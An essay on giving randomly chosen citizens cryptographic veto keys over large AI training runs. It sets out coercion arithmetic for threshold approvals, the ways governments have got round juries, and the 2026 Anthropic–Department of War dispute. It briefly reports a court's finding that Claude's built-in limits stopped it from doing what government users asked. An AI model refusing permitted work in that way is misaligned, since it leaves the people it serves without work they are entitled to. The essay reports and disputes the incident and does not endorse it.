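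Intel already sells processors with features that customers can unlock later by buying a licence, which shows that the basic idea of a licensed chip is sound. But these customers want the feature, and hardly any of them would spend millions trying to break the lock.

The law is less developed than the engineering, and citizens have no vote in current US oversight of AI. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the existing measures: voluntary commitments, evaluations by a government centre before deployment, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models. Stanger notes that the scheme's tests are classified and that its detailed framework went privately to a handful of companies.

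### Who would hold the keys?

Very few people have proposed that citizens hold cryptographic keys to AI compute, and there seems to be no detailed plan for randomly chosen people to do so. The literatures on keys and on citizens have developed almost separately.

The proposals that involve keys give them to governments or international bodies. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) presented the idea as "shareable execution control", which would give each stakeholder control over part of a system's operation, and compared it to a hiring committee, where one member who objects strongly enough can usually block a candidate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described digital "votes" and "vetoes" over large amounts of compute and compared them to the coded locks on nuclear weapons. It called the idea speculative and perhaps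 justified only in extreme scenarios, partly because every party with a veto would gain enormous power.

Later designs differ mostly in how many must agree. According to Ansari, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require all parties to approve a large training run before it begins. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a signature that could come from any one of a set of governments, a majority of them, or all of them. Buterin proposes that three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, sign once a week, and that industrial AI chips stop if any of the three does not sign.

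Buterin's signatures would also cover every chip at once, so nobody could use the system to punish one company or exempt a favoured army. But it would be a poor defence against a coup, since stopping one group would require switching off everyone's industrial chips. Requiring approval for each machine or run would make it possible to block a single dangerous project, but also a harmless one. Gomes (2026) warns in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that whoever controls multiple-signature schemes might deny people computing power for political reasons.

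The proposals with randomly chosen citizens give them other jobs:

- Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, called for citizens chosen by lot to help govern AI, with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, in Fortune (2023). More recently Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a worldwide consultation leading to a global citizens' assembly. The result would carry moral weight, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court could enforce it.
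- Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, wants 100 citizens to serve two-year terms and select three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train a model on one of them, and others could ignore them.
- One Project's *How to Make AI* would give assemblies binding authority over safety limits and deployment standards, which experts would then carry out.
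- Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, do propose vetoes, but for groups with a stake in high-risk systems. Their citizen panels deliberate on medium-risk ones, so ordinary people have less power where more is at risk.

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* probably comes closest to a lay veto over AI compute. It proposes several randomly selected juries to oversee advanced AI in parallel, one of which would review safety. Such a jury lacks a way to make its refusal take effect without relying on officials, and keys could provide one.

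Citizens rarely appear in the technical designs, partly because deciding whether a training run is dangerous is harder than following most trials, which jurors can do with no training. Citizens' assemblies on weighty questions take about 20 days with around 100 people, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), and Frazier's council would need a three-month briefing before it started. A panel that takes months to train can't disband after one decision, as a jury does, so officials and companies would have time to get to know its members. One compromise would be to train a large pool and draw twelve new members from it by lot for each request, though whoever ran the training would still influence them all.

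### Twelve keyholders, nine approvals

Suppose a protected run needs approval from nine of twelve keyholders, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of being coerced. Those who aren't coerced act as they should. The arithmetic is the same as for threatened jurors, except that here coercion to approve and coercion to refuse both matter.

The first case is a run that ought to be refused. The uncoerced keyholders refuse it, so it goes ahead only if at least nine have been coerced into signing. There are 220 ways to pick nine people out of twelve, so the chance of exactly nine is 220 × 0.3⁹ × 0.7³, or 0.00149. The chances of exactly ten, eleven and twelve add another 0.00021, so the total chance of a forced approval is 0.0017, or about 0.2 per cent.

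Now take a run that ought to be approved. Twelve minus nine plus one is four, so four coerced refusals are enough to stop it. It survives only if three or fewer keyholders have been coerced:

- none: 0.7¹² = 0.014
- exactly one: 12 × 0.3 × 0.7¹¹ = 0.071
- exactly two: 66 × 0.3² × 0.7¹⁰ = 0.168
- exactly three: 220 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁹ = 0.240

These add up to 0.493, so the chance of a forced refusal is about 51 per cent. Someone trying to stop a legitimate run is about 300 times more likely to succeed than someone trying to force a dangerous one through.

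| Approvals needed out of 12 | Forced approval | Refusals that block | Forced refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.9% | 6 | 12% |
| 8 | 0.9% | 5 | 28% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 4 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 3 | 75% |
| 12 | 0.00005% | 1 | 99% |

If all twelve keyholders must approve, the chance of a forced approval is about one in two million. But one coerced keyholder is enough to block the run, and the chance that nobody has been coerced is only 1.4 per cent. For a fixed number of keyholders, requiring more approvals makes it harder to force an approval but easier to block a run.

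A larger panel eases the tradeoff between forced refusals and forced approvals. With 100 keyholders and 60 approvals needed, a forced refusal takes 41 coerced people and has a chance of about 1 per cent, while a forced approval is practically impossible. The threshold still matters. If 75 approvals were needed, 26 refusals would block a run, and since about 30 keyholders would typically be coerced, the chance of a forced refusal would be 84 per cent. As with jurors, these figures hold only if threats reach people separately, and one law threatening keyholders with prison could reach the whole panel at once.

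Ordinary absences could also block approval. Suppose nobody is coerced, but each of the twelve members has a 10 per cent chance of being ill, travelling or locked out of a device when a signature is due. A panel that needs nine approvals would then fall short 2.6 per cent of the time. That is tolerable for a few dozen training runs a year, which could wait. If chips needed a new approval every week, as in Buterin's scheme, the chance of at least one lapse in a year would be about 74 per cent, and each lapse would shut down all the chips. A grace period would reduce that risk, but it would also let anyone misusing the chips continue for a while after a refusal.

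A government would notice the projects the panel blocked long before it noticed any harm the panel prevented, because stopping a dangerous run has no visible result, whereas a blocked military or medical project has a minister, a budget and angry supporters. Officials would also struggle to tell whether four refusals came from threats, bribes or honest doubt, particularly if keyholders gave no reasons. They could say that a foreign rival had threatened or bribed the keyholders, and they might sometimes be right. A minister who wanted to remove the keyholders could rely on a forecast, as the Diplock Commission did with juries, and could cite the 51 per cent.

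## Which ways round a jury would also work against a lay veto over AI compute?

Suppose a statute requires nine of twelve randomly chosen keyholders to approve any very large training run or deployment, and the chips will not start the job without their signatures. Keyholders who block something important will make enemies in government, and a government can get rid of them by changing the law, without touching the chips. Each of the six methods that governments have used against juries has a counterpart that would work against keyholders, and some of these counterparts are already in AI laws or bills.

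### The six routes applied to compute

The most direct way round a lay veto is to repeal it, as Singapore did with its juries. How hard that is depends on what created the veto. Laws are hard to pass but also hard to remove, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups*, whereas a company can easily adopt or drop an internal policy. A presidential order is nearly as easy to drop. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered AI companies to report on their training runs, relying on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets US presidents direct private industry for national defence (examined in Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). President Donald Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

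A higher legislature can also end a scheme without naming it, much as Beijing's security law overrode whatever protection Hong Kong's Basic Law gave to juries. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress in 2026, would override state laws on three functions but leave states free to regulate deployment, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. If California set up keyholders for training runs, such a clause might abolish them, depending on how courts read it.

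A national security exemption would do what the list of scheduled offences did in Northern Ireland. The European Union's AI Act already has one. Article 2, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it applies to private contractors as well as armies. Negotiators settled the exemption in the final stages of the talks, and Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, points out that national security is hard to tell apart from public security, which the Act does cover. The EU had little choice, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. But the same exemption in a keyholder law would remove much of the reason for having keyholders, because heads of state and military officials could claim it. Davidson and colleagues think these two groups, along with the leaders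 of AI projects, are the people most likely to stage a coup with AI.

With a certificate, a minister would exempt one run at a time. This would matter more for compute than for juries, because so few runs would be protected. Northern Ireland's Director issues about 18 certificates a year, roughly 1 per cent of the Crown Court's cases. If keyholders received 36 requests a year, 18 certificates would exempt half of them, presumably the half the government cared about most.

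Moving the work elsewhere corresponds to a change of forum. A ministry could use its own military computers or rent chips in a country without keyholders. A developer could keep a project below the size limit. The FRONTIER bill's limit is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, so a run of 5 × 10²⁵ would exceed the EU's limit but not the bill's. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warns that such limits go out of date as chips and training methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given model to a third each year, a project that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year. Under a limit of 10²⁶, it would then no longer need the keyholders' approval, even if the law stayed the same.

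If the keyholders refuse, the government can ask again, as American prosecutors did when they took the case against Letitia James to grand juries in Norfolk and then Alexandria. Suppose the public is evenly divided on a project, so each randomly drawn keyholder has a 50 per cent chance of approving it. If approval takes nine keyholders out of twelve, a single panel will approve only 7 per cent of the time, but at least one of ten new panels will approve 53 per cent of the time. If approval takes 60 keyholders out of 100, the chance falls to about 3 per cent for one panel and 25 per cent for ten. A limit on repeat requests would help more than a larger panel.

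A government could also override the keyholders' refusal. The Defense Production Act authorises the president to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, and a data centre is plainly a facility. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting the AI company Anthropic, calls the Act's broader powers largely untested. Under the current rules, a company may refuse an order for a service it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. An operator could argue that it doesn't supply computing time without the keyholders' approval. But disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, so most operators would probably comply and sue afterwards. A keyholder law should therefore specify whether it or the Defense Production Act prevails.

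The last route is to control who can be chosen. Anyone who reviews a secret military project needs a government security clearance. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get permission to support classified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If keyholders needed similar vetting, the lottery would include only people security officials had already accepted.

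Supporters of a veto might weaken the lottery too. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Subramanyam Sahoo and three co-authors want people from the communities that military and surveillance systems harm to sit on the bodies that hold the veto, with the same power as the technical experts. These people may well know things that the experts don't. But opponents can more easily call appointed representatives partisan than people chosen by lot, and Sahoo's team accepts that hostile actors could capture such a body.

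### Punishing the people who refuse

Governments use these six routes against juries because, since Bushell's Case, they can no longer punish jurors for their verdicts. Keyholders would have no such immunity unless a law gave it to them. A dispute in 2026 shows how fast a government can punish a refusal.

US defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk"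 or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The label is meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage government systems.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

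Anthropic sued in two courts because the department relied on two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures were in place. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

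A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other statute, by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for it. Katsas thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, while Lin thought it had wanted to make an example of a critic. Katsas also noted that Claude's built-in limits had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin found that the incident the government kept citing involved the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its rules on the military. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,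 expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic is a supplier, and even Lin accepted that the department could buy from someone else. A keyholder's refusal would be harder to get round in this way if the scheme covered every large data centre. But the penalty came a day after Anthropic refused, and Lin's ruling came six months later. A keyholder with an ordinary job probably could not wait that long, as a company worth billions can. Any keyholder law would need to begin with the immunity that Bushell won for jurors. Sahoo and co-authors also ask for protection against retaliation, though their proposal is mainly about researchers.

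### Why keyholders might last longer than juries

When a legislature removes a jury, a judge takes over and the trial goes ahead, but repealing a keyholder law would not by itself start any computers. If the chips need nine signatures, the government would still have to get the manufacturer or the operator to change the signature check. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones, and Rozenshtein recalls that a magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. A statute that clearly gave it would remove this obstacle, so refusal by default would mainly delay the government.

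The Red Brigades trial in Turin, which could not go on without willing citizens, is the closest thing in the jury record to refusal by default. The delay gave supporters of the lay judges time to organise, but it also gave six senators a reason to propose removing the lay judges.

Data centres are also harder to replace than courts. Hong Kong brought its 2026 security regulation into force in one day, but a government would usually need years to plan, build and connect to the power grid a large data centre exempt from the veto. Some computing power can be installed faster. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in about four months. A legislature that can exempt existing data centres also wouldn't need to build new ones.

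Keyholders could also live in several countries, so that no single parliament could abolish the panel. Suppose, though, that three countries choose four keyholders each and a run needs nine approvals. Four refusals would block a run, so any government that controls its own four keyholders could stop projects in all three countries. If a run needs eight approvals, blocking it takes five refusals. No government can then force or block a run alone, but any two acting together can do either. Keyholders abroad are also safer from a government that threatens its own citizens with prison.

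Even so, a parliament could order the data centres on its territory to ignore the foreign keys, just as a state can leave a treaty. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose inspections *Dial E* presents as a veto that works, and tested a bomb three years later. Foreign keyholders would also be an easy political target. Trump accused Anthropic, an American company, of trying to dictate how the military fights, and the same complaint about foreigners would probably win more support.

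### Why they might not last as long

English juries had existed for nearly eight centuries when the House of Lords defended them in 2000. Keyholders would start with no history and, for the first few years, very few well-known decisions. Japan suspended its juries at a similar stage and has not restored them.

No profession would depend on keyholders as barristers depend on jury trials. Anthropic's case is some evidence that others would defend them anyway. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs on the company's side from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. But they were supporting a famous company with good lawyers, and some were also protecting their own business. CCIA, a trade association that had joined one of the briefs, objects in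 *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Technology companies would be asking keyholders for permission, so many of them would oppose the veto.

Secrecy would make it even harder for keyholders to win support. Most jury trials are public, so people who followed the evidence can judge whether an acquittal was reasonable. But keyholders who refused a classified project could not explain why. The minister could tell the public how much harm the refusal had done, and nobody who knew the facts would be free to answer.

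A standing panel is also easier to target than a new jury for each case. Suppose that each month there is a 5 per cent chance that someone bribes or frightens any given keyholder, who then stays under that person's control. If a new panel serves for one month, the chance that at least nine of its twelve members are controlled by the end is less than one in a billion. After a year in office it is about 4 per cent, and after two years, the term that Frazier proposes for a citizens' council on AI, it is 52 per cent. Drawing a new panel for each request would fix this, but it would also give a refused applicant more reason to ask again, because a new panel might give a different answer. A standing panel that has refused once will usually refuse again. It is probably best to draw a new panel each time and strictly limit repeat requests.

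The pressure to override would also be stronger. An acquittal frees one defendant, whereas a refused run might leave an army without a system that its enemy has. Judges take that risk seriously. In March 2026 Anthropic asked for its "supply-chain risk" label to be suspended. The appeals court refused in April, after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the order. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson was one of the three judges who issued it, though she later thought the government was wrong and dissented in September.

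### A refusal in a crisis

Suppose war looks likely and the defence ministry wants most of the country's AI chips for 60 days to train a system that directs drones. Five of the twelve keyholders refuse, one more than it takes to block the run. An outsider can't tell whether they think the system is too dangerous or a foreign intelligence service has threatened their families.

Under an exemption by category, the ministry's lawyers would have classified the run as military and started it without sending the request to the keyholders. This is fast, and it makes threats against keyholders pointless. But the ministry could use the same exemption for a system meant to control crowds in the capital, and a court could not easily correct a false classification that nobody outside the ministry knew about. The panel would go on approving medical and commercial projects, and its published figures would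 look healthy, as the figures for ordinary Russian murder trials would have looked after 2008.

Under a certificate, the minister would sign a statement that the run is urgent and the panel can't be trusted with it. The run would start a day or so late. At least there would be a document that a journalist might learn about and a court might review. If the law allowed review only for bad faith, as in Hong Kong and Northern Ireland, the minister would almost always win, because the evidence of it would be in files nobody else could see. Lin could rule against the government largely because she had its records. They showed that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and that the department went on negotiating a contract with it afterwards.

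An exception modelled on England's section 44 would require the ministry to go to a judge, who would have to be sure that someone had threatened or bribed the keyholders and that a new, protected panel would not solve the problem. A judge who found threats would usually order a new panel of twelve and keep their names secret. If there were no threats, the ministry would lose, because disagreeing with the keyholders would not be grounds for overriding them. The exemption and the certificate, by contrast, produce the same result whether the keyholders were frightened or had simply said no.

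The ministry would object to the delay, with some reason. The appeals court took four weeks to decide Anthropic's emergency request, almost half the length of the imagined training run. A law could set a deadline of a few days. It could also let training begin while the judge considers whether the ministry may use the finished system. That would save time, but a system is harder to refuse once it exists and a lot of money has been spent on it.

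### When an override is right

A threatened panel can serve the people who threaten it. If a foreign power can frighten four of twelve keyholders, it can switch off part of a country's defence without a military attack, and citizens who never chose to be a military target will suffer. Defenders of a lay veto therefore can't respond that every override is an abuse.

A related argument applies even without threats. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a conservative think tank, argues that the military can't plan around a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer still agrees with Lin that courts should be able to review national security decisions. The argument is stronger against a company than against keyholders, because a supplier that adds conditions puts its own judgment above that of elected officials, while keyholders would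 get their power from a statute passed by the legislature. It still has some force against keyholders, because the twelve might know little about war and would not have to answer for a mistake as officeholders do.

Threats against keyholders justify replacing them, and justify an override only if the replacements would be in the same danger. A refusal that is mistaken but freely made is a harder problem. One answer is to let the legislature override it by a public vote on a single named project. The English Parliament used a comparable power in 1696 against Sir John Fenwick, who had plotted against William III. Treason required two witnesses, and Fenwick's friends had got one of them out of the country. Parliament instead passed an act of attainder, a law that declares a named person guilty without a trial, and he was beheaded in January 1697. Fenwick was very probably guilty, but the US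 Constitution bans such acts because a legislature could use them to condemn anyone. An override vote would be less dangerous, since it would start a project rather than kill a person, but a simple majority would be easy to get in a crisis, as it was when most MPs accepted juryless trials in 1973. Requiring two thirds would at least mean persuading part of the opposition.

### Which limits on exceptions have worked

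The jury record most strongly supports a high standard of proof. England, which requires proof of tampering to the criminal standard, has had only about six known juryless trials since 2010. In Northern Ireland, which has about one-thirtieth of the population, the Director of Public Prosecutions needs only a suspicion and issues about three times that many certificates for juryless trials every year. Northern Ireland has far more paramilitary violence, so the legal test explains only part of the gap. Still, England's Court of Appeal overturned one order for a juryless trial, even though the danger was real, because lighter protection would be enough. A keyholder law could adopt England's test and specify that a forecast does not count as proof. If the proof were secret, a lawyer with a security clearance could challenge it on the keyholders' behalf, as happens in some British deportation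 cases.

England also shows the value of an independent decider, since it took other judges to overturn that order. Current American proposals mostly give the government the power to block AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to stop dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would give courts a role. Independent verifiers would check the most powerful models, and an attorney general could ask a court to block one, Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains. But if nobody goes to court, the developer can release the model. With keyholders, the burden of going to court should fall on whoever wants to override them.

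Davidson and colleagues suggest something similar for military AI, where orders might need approval from several senior officials and a judge might be able to veto them. LawAI wants Congress to stop officials using ill-suited legal powers against AI companies without due process. Neither reform would make judges more willing to oppose the government in wartime. In *Quirin*, the Supreme Court published its full reasons only after six of the saboteurs had been executed.

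Expiry dates have done much less. Northern Ireland's two-year power is on its ninth renewal. Congress has extended the Defense Production Act many times since 1950, and when Hegseth threatened to use it in February 2026, the latest extension had only seven months to run. Officials who can renew a power usually do. It would be better to put an expiry date on each override, because the chips could enforce it, which is not possible with a jury statute. An approval under threshold authorisation runs out after a stated number of operations. If an override did the same, the chips would stop unless the ministry went back to the judge.

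Publishing refusals takes little effort and has proved useful. Because the Northern Ireland Office publishes the number of certificates the Director refuses, anyone can see that refusals rose from 6 to 17 per cent of requests. Russia's court statistics allowed similar checks until officials took them offline. For keyholders, a government could publish the number of refusals and overrides immediately, and the reasons after a fixed number of years. It should also publish what happened after each refusal, including each time a judge refused an override, so that later judges can see whether the disasters the ministry predicted happened.
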